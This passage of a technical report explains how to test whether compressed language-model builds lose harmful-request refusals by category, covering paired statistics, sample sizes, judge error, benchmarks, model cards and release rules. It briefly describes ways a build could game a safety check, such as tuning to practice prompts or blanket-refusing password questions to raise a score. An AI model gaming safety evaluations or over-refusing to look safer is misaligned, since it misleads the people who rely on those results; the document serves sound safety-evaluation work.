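with a maximum of 1. If 20 labels changed and 15 of them were lost refusals, p is 0.04. With 14 lost and 6 gained, it is 0.12. In the jailbreak test, Llama-3.2-3B stopped complying with 54 requests and started complying with 13, which gives a p-value of less than one in a million.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more precise. For Qwen2.5-3B, where the two models gave harmful replies to 18.0% and 24.2% of requests and churn was 18.0%, testing each model on a separate set of prompts would require nearly twice as many prompts per model for the same precision.

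However, a small category may have too few changed labels for the test to detect a loss. Five lost refusals and no gains give a p-value of 0.06, so at least six labels must change before any result can be significant at the 5% level. The invented build's 30-point cyber loss is clearly significant, because the build lost 12 refusals out of 40 and gained none (p = 0.0005). If it had lost 6 and gained 2, a 10-point loss, the p-value would be 0.29.

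The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. The model's responses to twenty rewordings of the same malware request may all change together, so the rewordings provide much less evidence than twenty different requests. Testers should treat such rewordings as one group when calculating the uncertainty.

### How many prompts a category needs

The number of prompts depends on the churn *c* and the size of the shift *d* that the tester wants to detect, both written as fractions. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the usual approximation is

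*n* = [1.96 × √*c* + 0.84 × √(*c* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

With 18% churn and a 10-point loss, the build loses refusals on 14% of the prompts and gains them on 4%, and the formula gives 139 prompts. If the tester checks twelve categories and divides the significance threshold by twelve to account for the multiple comparisons, 1.96 becomes 2.87 and each category needs about 244 prompts.

The table assumes 18% churn. The third column is the average apparent loss in the worst of twelve categories when none has really changed. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a real 10-point loss. These are approximations, and the exact test does slightly worse in small categories.

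| Prompts in category | Standard deviation of the shift | Worst of twelve by chance | Detected, uncorrected | Detected, corrected for twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.7 | −10.9 | 31% | 8% |
| 100 | 4.2 | −6.9 | 66% | 30% |
| 139 | 3.6 | −5.9 | 80% | 46% |
| 244 | 2.7 | −4.4 | 96% | 80% |
| 445 | 2.0 | −3.3 | over 99% | 98% |

With 40 prompts per category, a corrected test would miss a real 10-point loss more than nine times out of ten, so a non-significant result is no evidence of safety.

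To show that a category has not lost more than some amount *m*, a tester needs the whole plausible range of losses to be smaller than *m*. If the true shift is zero, an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% test requires

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *c* / *m*²

With 18% churn, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points takes about 445 prompts. How large a loss to permit is a separate decision for the developer. At that sample size, a build with no losses has an 80% chance of passing the test in any one category, but if results are independent, it would pass in all twelve only 7% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all twelve to 80% takes about 1,000 prompts per category, or 12,000 in total.

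Testers need fewer prompts when churn is lower. If 3% of labels change, as in the 8-bit build of Qwen3-4B, about 74 prompts are enough to rule out a 5-point loss in one category. Testers could run a pilot to estimate the churn in each category before deciding how many prompts to write.

Detecting large losses also takes fewer prompts. In Kadadekar's nine builds with hidden losses, refusal rates measured by phrase matching on 220 prompts fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. With 18% churn and no real shift, chance would move such a rate by more than about 6 points only one time in 20. The sceptical argument therefore applies mainly to moderate losses in small categories, though this calculation doesn't account for errors by the phrase matcher.

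When a model samples its replies at random, a tester can also reduce noise by repeating each prompt. Kaya found that two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B differed on 18.9% of requests, while the original and the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%. Nearly all of the differences between the original and the 4-bit build therefore came from sampling. If compression did not change any prompt's chance of refusal, averaging five replies per prompt would cut the standard deviation of the change in a 40-prompt category's refusal rate from about 7 percentage points to 3.

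The number of repeats worth running depends on the temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single reply agreed with the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. However, repeats don't make 40 prompts more representative of everything people might ask about cyber, so they can't replace new prompts.

### Twelve tests at once

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Half of false alarms are apparent gains, so each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss, and the chance of at least one false loss in twelve tests is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

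The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve categories, a p-value must be below 0.0042 (0.05 / 12). This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real losses harder to detect. In a category with fewer than nine changed labels, no result can be significant after this correction, even if every change is a lost refusal.

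Kaya used Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and detects at least as many losses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 12, the next with 0.05 / 11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0020, 0.0044 and 0.0300. Bonferroni flags only the first category, but Holm's method also flags the second because 0.0044 is below 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0045.

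The correction has to cover every comparison the tester looked at. A publisher who tests five builds in twelve categories has run 60 tests, and detecting a 10-point loss then takes about 311 prompts per category. Alternatively, the publisher can screen all the categories with a small set of prompts, then write new prompts for the one that looks worst. The second test involves only one category, so 139 new prompts are enough to detect a 10-point loss. But a screen with 40 prompts per category can easily pick the wrong one, and the second test would then miss the real loss.

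### Borrowing strength from other categories

Partial pooling estimates each category's shift by combining its own result with the average of all categories. The fewer prompts a category has, the more its estimate moves towards the average:

estimate = *B* × category's own shift + (1 − *B*) × average shift

*B* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation due to chance, and *t* is the standard deviation of the true shifts across categories. With 18% churn and 40 prompts, *s*² is 45. If *t* is 5 points, *t*² is 25 and *B* is 25 / 70, or 0.36.

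Suppose the average shift is −1 and one category shows a shift of −15. The pooled estimate for that category is 0.36 × (−15) + 0.64 × (−1), or about −6. If the category had 445 prompts, *B* would be 0.86 instead of 0.36, and the estimate would be about −13. Pooling corrects for the tendency of the worst result in a small category to look worse than it is.

Partial pooling also shrinks real losses. If cyber refusals had truly collapsed and the measured change in that category were −30, the pooled estimate would be only about −11. The method assumes that the categories' true shifts are similar in size, and a loss confined to one category violates that assumption.

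The tester also has to estimate *t* from the results, usually by subtracting *s*² from the variance of the observed shifts. With only twelve categories, this estimate is rough. If the observed variance is below 45, the estimate of *t* is zero and every category gets the average shift, which completely hides any category loss. Pooled estimates are useful for judging how large a typical loss is likely to be, but a tester looking for a collapse in one category should also test each category's own result.

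### Judge errors that differ by category

All these calculations treat the labels as correct. Let *r* be a model's true refusal rate, *q*₁ the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and *q*₀ the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not refused. The measured rate is then

measured rate = *q*₁ × *r* + (1 − *q*₀) × (1 − *r*) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) × *r* + (1 − *q*₀)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relation for judge models in general. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the last term cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. The measured shift is then the true shift multiplied by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

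Some judges have a very low J. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. The last two columns below are calculated from its published figures.

| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies passed | A true 10-point rise in harmful replies appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 8.1 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 5.2 points |
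| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 0.5 points |

If J differs between categories, the same true loss will look different in each. With a J of 0.9 for fraud and 0.4 for cyber, a true 10-point loss in both would appear as 9 points in fraud and 4 in cyber. A tester would then wrongly conclude that fraud is the main problem.

Judges make different errors in different categories. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a judge model's labels with human labels on 5,000 decisions, each about one reply and one type of harm. Violence accounted for 118 of the 233 false alarms, and sexual content for 34 of the 76 harmful cases that the judge missed. Self-harm had 43 false alarms and 11 misses. Many false alarms came from safe replies that used words associated with harm, including replies that offered crisis support. If a compressed model offered such support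 more often, this judge might rate it as less safe on self-harm.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated replies into five languages and checked whether six LLM judges kept the same labels. On requests about violence, self-harm and crime, four judges scored 0.75 to 0.80 for agreement on safety, where 1 is perfect. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the same four scored 0.29 to 0.58. These scores are lower partly because some judges rarely called the advice unsafe, which makes this kind of score unstable. There were no human labels, so high agreement doesn't show that a judge's labels were correct.

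If the judge makes different errors on the original and compressed models, the measured refusal rates can show a loss that isn't real. Suppose both models actually refuse 90% of self-harm requests, and the judge mislabels 5% of each model's other replies as refusals. It recognises 95% of the original's refusals but only 85% of the compressed model's, because their wording is less familiar. The measured rates are then 86% and 77%, a false loss of 9 points.

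A judge's errors can also hide a real loss. Suppose the build truly refuses only 80%. If the judge recognises 95% of those refusals, as it does for the original, but misclassifies half of the other replies as refusals, the measured rate is 0.95 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 86%, the same as the original's. Such errors are plausible when a reply opens like a refusal and then begins to help. Kaya found many such replies from Qwen2.5-3B, often cut off by the length limit just as they began to comply. Across both versions of the model, 21.1% of replies were harmful according to the judge and 38.3% according to the human labels.

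Testers can correct for known errors by solving the formula for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

corrected rate = (measured rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

They estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample of replies that people have labelled. But using the original's error rates for both models can make a false loss larger. In the false-loss example, it would change the measured rates of 86% and 77% to 90% and 80%, increasing the false loss from 9 points to 10.

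*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice. One judge had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers to maths questions and 0.67 for another's, so a shared correction was reasonable. In biology, its J was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. With a gap like that, a shared correction can give a difference with the wrong sign and apparent confidence, as happened in one of the paper's comparisons. The two models came from different developers, so the judge's J may differ less between a compressed build and its original, but a tester can only find out by checking labels for both.

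Testers should at least use the same judge for both the original model and the compressed build. When Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies, the refusal rate was 87.0% with one and 80.4% with the other. Scoring the original with the first judge and the build with the second could therefore create an apparent loss of 6.6 points.

Labeling replies by hand takes more work, but a tester needs to do it only for categories that look suspicious. In a category of 40 prompts, the two models write only 80 replies, so one person can read them all without being told which model wrote each one.

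## Reporting by category and setting limits for release

To find out whether a compressed model refuses fewer cyber or self-harm requests than the original, a tester needs results for both models on the same prompts, separated by category. Some safety benchmarks report results by category, and many publishers of compressed models compare them with the originals, but evaluations rarely do both.

### Benchmarks with harm categories

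AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, each with 1,000 prompts in a hidden official set and another 1,000 in a practice set. Some prompts are open requests for something harmful, and others add a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Several judge models together label whether each reply violates the benchmark's standard. Suicide and self-harm has its own category, while hacking falls under nonviolent crimes, along with fraud, theft, drug offences and illegal gun-making.

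AILuminate gives each system an overall grade and a grade for each category. It grades a system by dividing its share of violating replies by a reference share. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", a lower ratio earns "Very Good", and higher ratios earn "Fair" or "Poor". "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violating replies.

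These grades are too coarse to detect most losses from compression. Under the category cut-offs in MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, "Good" for indiscriminate weapons covers 15.1% to 45.2% violating replies, so a build could go from 16% to 45% and keep its grade. Errors by the judge models make losses even harder to detect. Ghosh and colleagues tuned these models to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones, and the margin of error on a score can span more than one grade.

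MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* counts a system as different after any change that affects how it turns a prompt into a reply, so an original model's grade doesn't carry over to its compressed builds. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems, including an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B graded "Good". The 16-bit original isn't listed, so readers can't tell whether compression changed anything. The build's publisher couldn't calculate churn from the official test either, because MLCommons releases only the grades. The practice test shows the label for each prompt.

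MLCommons's newer jailbreak benchmark reports a "Resilience Gap", the drop in a system's safety between ordinary prompts and attacks. MLCommons found a gap in all 39 models it tested. It could report the difference between an original model and its compressed build in the same way. MLCommons warns, though, that the judge's error rates in the draft version are still too high for high-stakes decisions.

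*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides harms more finely, into 44 categories of ten prompts each. Xie, Qi and colleagues balanced the categories after finding that ten earlier datasets had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. They published how often each of 56 models fulfilled the requests in each category.

With ten prompts in a category, one changed label moves its score by 10 points. A build could lose five of its ten self-harm refusals, gain none, and still show no statistically significant loss, because a paired test needs at least six changed labels. Xie and colleagues also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, for example in slang or in Tamil, which gives 210 prompts per category but still only ten separate requests. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (2024) divides harms more finely, with 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, or about 18 per category.

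SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as refusal, so a badly damaged compressed model would look very safe unless the tester added an "invalid" label like that of Al Hakim and colleagues. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests when the prompts lacked the usual formatting markers, so testers need to use the same prompt format for the original and compressed models.

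### Model cards of compressed builds

Publishers describe their builds on download pages called model cards, which vary a good deal, even from one publisher. Red Hat, a software company, releases many compressed models. Its card for *Muse-Glimmer-30B-W4A16*, a 4-bit build of a 2026 Meta model, includes instructions for making and running the build but no test results. The only check in the card's code is to have the build continue the words "Hello my name is".

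Other cards report tests of general ability. Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024) gives the build's scores as percentages of the original's, labelled "recovery". Recovery ranges from 93.0% on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, to 99.7% on a coding test. *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-FP8* lists the scores of the original and the 8-bit build side by side on five ability tests and TruthfulQA.

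Publishers of GGUF files often measure how closely a build's predictions match those of the original model. *LFM2.5-2.6B GGUF* does this for six builds of one model, and Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* does it for a popular publisher's builds.

| Source | What it covers | Prompts per harm category | Build and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, official test | 12 harm categories | 1,000 | One 8-bit build, without its original |
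| SORRY-Bench | 44 harm categories | 10 | No comparison |
| Red Hat, Muse-Glimmer 4-bit | No tests | None | Neither tested |
| Neural Magic, Llama 3.1 8B 4-bit | General ability | None | Build as a percentage of original |
| *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-FP8* | General ability, truthfulness | None | Both |
| *LFM2.5-2.6B GGUF* | Similarity of predictions | None | Six builds, each against the original |

Recovery is a poor measure for refusals because it can stay high even when the model fails to refuse many more harmful requests. If the original model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the compressed model refuses 93%, recovery is 95%, but the share of requests not refused has risen from 2% to 7%.

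Similarity of predictions has a different weakness. The usual measure is KL divergence. If the original gives each possible next token a probability *p* and the build gives it *q*, then

KL divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

KL divergence is zero when the original and compressed models agree exactly. Unsloth aims to keep its average low because it correlates closely with answer flips. Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* says smaller builds may follow depending on their KL scores, which makes KL divergence a kind of release rule.

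A small divergence can still turn a refusal into compliance. Suppose a reply can begin only with "I can't" or "Sure", and compression lowers the probability of "I can't" from 55% to 45%. The divergence is only 0.02, but "Sure" is now the more likely opening. If the probability instead falls from 95% to 85% on another prompt, the divergence is 0.05, more than twice as large, but "I can't" is still the more likely opening. An average over ordinary text also includes few of the points where a model either refuses or complies.

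Publishers can report safety in more detail when a model's purpose is safety. Red Hat's *Llama-Guard-4-12B-quantized.w4a16* is a compressed version of a model that screens for harmful content. Its card lists separate results for each test set, covering both the original and the compressed version. On one set of AdvBench prompts, for example, the original caught 93.1% of the harmful items and the compressed version caught 93.8%. A chat model's card could use the same layout for refusals.

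Some researchers break safety results down by category. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports accuracy in each SafetyBench category for 4-bit models, and argues that these multiple-choice scores are a reliable proxy for safe replies. The edited Llama that kept its SafetyBench average but gave far fewer safe replies is strong evidence against this claim.

### What a useful report would contain

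A publisher could report each category in one row. The figures here are invented.

| Category | Prompts | Original refuses | Build refuses | Shift (95% interval) | Lost / gained | Churn | Over-refusal, original → build | Unreadable, original → build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 400 | 88.0% | 83.0% | −5.0 (−8.6 to −1.4) | 38 / 18 | 14.0% | 6.0% → 5.0% | 0.0% → 1.5% |

The interval follows from the other columns. With *n* prompts, a shift *d* and churn *c*, both written as fractions, it is approximately

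*d* ± 1.96 × √((*c* − *d*²) / *n*)

The build refuses 20 fewer requests than the original, but 6 of its replies are unreadable, so readable replies that don't refuse rose by 14, or 3.5 points. Reporting only refusal rates would have overstated the increase in possible harm. Counting the unreadable replies as refusals would have hidden some of the damage to the model.

Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts on the same subject, such as how to recover a password saved in one's own browser. Without them, a publisher could raise the cyber score by making the build refuse every question about passwords, and the results would not show the over-refusal.

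Readers also need to know which file the publisher tested, since two files with the same Q4_K_M label can differ. A file hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, would identify it. The report should name the program, prompt format and sampling settings used for both models, and give the judge's error rates on each. It should also state how many builds the publisher tried before choosing this one.

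### Four release rules on the same builds

The publisher needs a rule for deciding from a table like this whether to release a build, and reasonable rules can lead to different decisions. The invented example below assumes that each category has enough prompts for random variation to be ignored.

| Category | Severity weight | Original refuses | Build A refuses | Build B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
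| Fraud | 1 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Cyber | 3 | 98% | 86% | 95% |
| Self-harm | 4 | 92% | 94% | 88% |

The average over categories falls by 2.7 points for build A and 2.0 for build B, so both would pass if the publisher looked only at this average and allowed a 3-point drop. Here are the results under four other rules.

| Rule | Limit | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor per category | Refuse at least 80% in every category | Pass (lowest is 80%) | Fail (fraud is 79%) |
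| Maximum loss | Lose at most 5 points in any category | Fail (cyber loses 12) | Pass (largest loss is 4) |
| Worst category | Lowest score at least equal to the original's lowest | Pass (80% against 78%) | Pass (79% against 78%) |
| Severity-weighted average | Drop by at most 2 points | Fail (drops 3.25) | Fail (drops 3.0) |

The floor gives the oddest results. It rejects build B over fraud, even though B is slightly better than the original in that category, and accepts build A, even though A fulfils seven times as many cyber requests as the original. A floor is useful for deciding whether to deploy a model at all, but it can't distinguish damage caused by compression from a weakness the original already had.

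An operator can use AILuminate's category grades as minimum requirements by insisting on "Good" in every category, but it is hard to decide how strict each minimum should be. In the French test, a system can violate the standard in 45.2% of its replies on weapons of mass destruction and still be graded "Good", but in only 14.7% of its replies on hate. The limits are based on the reference models' results, so they are loosest where those models do worst, even though few people would choose to be most lenient about weapons of mass destruction.

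The maximum-loss rule targets category losses directly. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, similarly proposes holding back a deployment if results get worse for the most important attack methods and types of content. However, if the original model is terrible, a build that is equally terrible can pass the maximum-loss rule. Publishers must also always compare each build with the 16-bit original. If they compared it with the previous build instead, a model could lose 5 points at every step and still pass.

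The worst-category rule compares a build's lowest category score with the original model's lowest, because with a fixed limit it would be the same as a common floor. It misses the cyber loss in build A completely because cyber started so far above fraud. It is therefore a poor test for losses caused by compression.

Both builds fail here when the average is weighted by severity, but gains in some categories can still offset losses in others. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If the publisher considered cyber no worse than fraud and gave it a weight of 1, build A would pass because its average would drop by only 0.3 points, though build B would still fail.

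For a publisher who compresses someone else's model, a maximum loss is the most sensible rule because it covers the change that the publisher controls. An operator who offers the model to users should also set a minimum score. The limits can be stricter for categories with more severe harms, for example 2 points for self-harm and 10 for copyright, and with separate limits a gain in copyright could no longer make up for a loss in self-harm.

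### "No significant loss" and "loss ruled out"

The publisher must also decide how to judge from real data whether a category is within the limit. One option is to pass a category if a test finds no significant loss. Another is to pass it only if the results exclude a loss above the limit. When there is too little data to tell, a category passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

In the invented results below, the measured shift is always −2 points, the churn is 18% and the limit is 5 points. The third column gives the largest loss compatible with the results, using a one-sided 95% bound.

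| Prompts | Lost / gained | Largest plausible loss | Significant loss found? | Loss above 5 points excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 / 4 | 11.9 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 100 / 80 | 4.2 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 500 / 400 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 prompts, the build passes a rule that requires only "no significant loss", although it may have lost nearly 12 points. Under that rule, a publisher could make any build more likely to pass by writing fewer prompts. With 5,000 prompts, the same rule fails a build whose loss is almost certainly within the limit. If the publisher instead had to rule out a loss above the limit, the first build would fail and the second would pass, and publishers would have a reason to run larger tests.

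MLCommons similarly cautions that a good grade in its results shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

Under the stricter rule, if a build must pass in every category, a true loss at the limit in any one of them gives it at most a 5% chance of release, however many categories there are. The publisher therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of categories to avoid releasing a bad build. However, more categories make false alarms more likely, because a harmless build has to pass every test. In the earlier calculation, limiting false alarms to one harmless build in five took about 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories, which is the size of AILuminate's practice set.

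A publisher may want to retest a build that narrowly fails. That's reasonable with new prompts, but each retry gives a bad build another chance to pass. Two attempts raise a 5% risk of passing a bad build to nearly 10%, so the publisher should set the number of attempts beforehand and use a stricter threshold for each.

### Cost and testing in stages

Labelling replies to 12,000 prompts for every build can be quick and inexpensive enough for a volunteer who converts models in their spare time. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight judge that labelled all 440 SORRY-Bench replies in about 11 seconds on one data-centre chip. At that speed, 12,000 replies would take about five minutes. GPT-4o could take 20 minutes and cost $3 to label 440 replies, so 12,000 would take about nine hours and cost about $80.

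The small judge agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o, which had no extra training (a kappa of 0.81 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the small judge's training data included labelled replies to the same 440 requests, so it might do worse on another suite without new human labels.

Generating the replies takes longer, and how much longer depends on the model and hardware. A publisher has to run the original model only once, so testing six builds takes seven runs. If the original model's developer published its label for each prompt, along with the judge and settings, anyone who made a build could calculate its shift and churn without running the 16-bit model, which may not fit on their machine.

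Testing in stages saves more. MLCommons offers AILuminate as a demo test with 10% of the practice prompts, a full practice test, an online practice test with the official judge and about half the full prompt set, and the official hidden test. If the demo prompts are spread evenly, each category has about 100. At this stage, a publisher could reject any build that loses more than 15 points in a category. With 18% churn, a build with no real loss would fail well under 1% of the time, and one with a 30-point loss in cyber would almost always fail.

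But a build with a 10-point loss would pass the demo stage nearly nine times out of ten. The publisher can therefore use the small test to reject builds, but shouldn't use it to approve them. Builds that pass still need to be tested on the full set, and the publisher should read the replies in any category that comes close to its limit.

An 8-bit build can shift more than a 4-bit one, as in the income test by Marcuzzi and colleagues, so it isn't reliable to test only the smallest build and assume that the larger ones are safer.

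Publishers can also divide their test prompts unevenly among categories. With 18% churn, a publisher needs about 2,800 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that a build with no true loss has lost less than 2 points. For a 10-point limit, about 110 are enough. A publisher that can run only a limited number of prompts could use most of them on self-harm and weapons and accept a less precise result for copyright.

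### Disputed categories and tuned builds

A category score can hide a loss just as an overall average can if the category is too broad. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category covers six kinds of offence, including cybercrime. If each kind has a sixth of the prompts, a 30-point loss on cybercrime lowers the category's score by only 5 points. Narrower categories would reveal the loss, but they need more prompts, and people disagree about their boundaries.

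SORRY-Bench's maintainers removed a category for impersonation because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied, according to the card for the *SORRY-Bench Human Judgment Dataset* (2025). The card for *sorry-bench-202503* (2025) invites users to skip categories they consider permissible, such as legal advice. Both choices are defensible, but a publisher who drops a category after seeing the results can hide the build's worst loss, so the list of categories has to be final before testing starts.

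A reply can also cause a different harm from the one in the prompt's label. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a reply to a defamation prompt that defames no one but helps with a crime. AILuminate would count this under defamation. The comparison between original and build remains fair because both answer the same prompts, but readers who go by the category name may misunderstand what got worse. Publishing each prompt's identifier and labels, with or without its text, would let others regroup the results.

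Once a test becomes a condition for release, publishers have a reason to tune their builds to it, and they can also do so by accident. Suppose a publisher makes 20 equally safe builds and tests each on a category of 40 prompts with 18% churn. If the random errors are independent, the highest-scoring build will appear about 12 points safer than it is.

Red Hat (2024) chose its compression settings on one set of general-ability benchmarks, then checked the compressed models on many others. The equivalent for safety is to reserve some prompts in every category and test only the final compressed model on them. AILuminate has a hidden set for this purpose, plus spare prompts to replace any that leak.

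Hidden prompts make paired comparisons harder because the publisher never sees the labels. MLCommons could solve this by running the tests on both the original and the build, then publishing the shift and churn in each category, which would reveal nothing about individual prompts. A build that does much better on the practice set than on the hidden set, relative to its original, has probably been tuned to the practice prompts.

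### Choices that data can't settle

Experiments can measure how far cyber refusals fell, but not how large a fall is acceptable or how many fulfilled fraud requests are as bad as one reply that encourages suicide. Evidence about likely victims and the severity of injuries can inform those judgements, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one harm against another.

Whether to set the limit in percentage points or as a ratio is also a value judgement. If refusals fall from 99% to 97%, the build has lost only 2 points, but it now fails to refuse three times as many requests. A maximum-loss rule in points would treat this change the same as a fall from 60% to 58%, while a ratio, which AILuminate uses for its grades, would distinguish them. Points make sense if every additional harmful reply matters equally, but a ratio makes more sense if the operator wants to keep refusals nearly certain,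 as with weapons.

A release rule also needs to limit how much usefulness can be lost. AILuminate doesn't score usefulness, and MLCommons acknowledges that a system could score well while producing nothing useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. Someone who repairs a build's refusals of harmful cybersecurity requests may therefore have to decide how many harmless ones it can refuse.

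The publisher also chooses the error rates. The sample sizes above are based on conventional rates, with a 5% chance of releasing a build whose loss is exactly at the limit and a 20% chance of rejecting a harmless one in any single category. For a category such as chemical weapons, a publisher might want a 1% risk of a wrong release, which would raise the number of prompts needed for a 5-point limit from about 445 to about 720.
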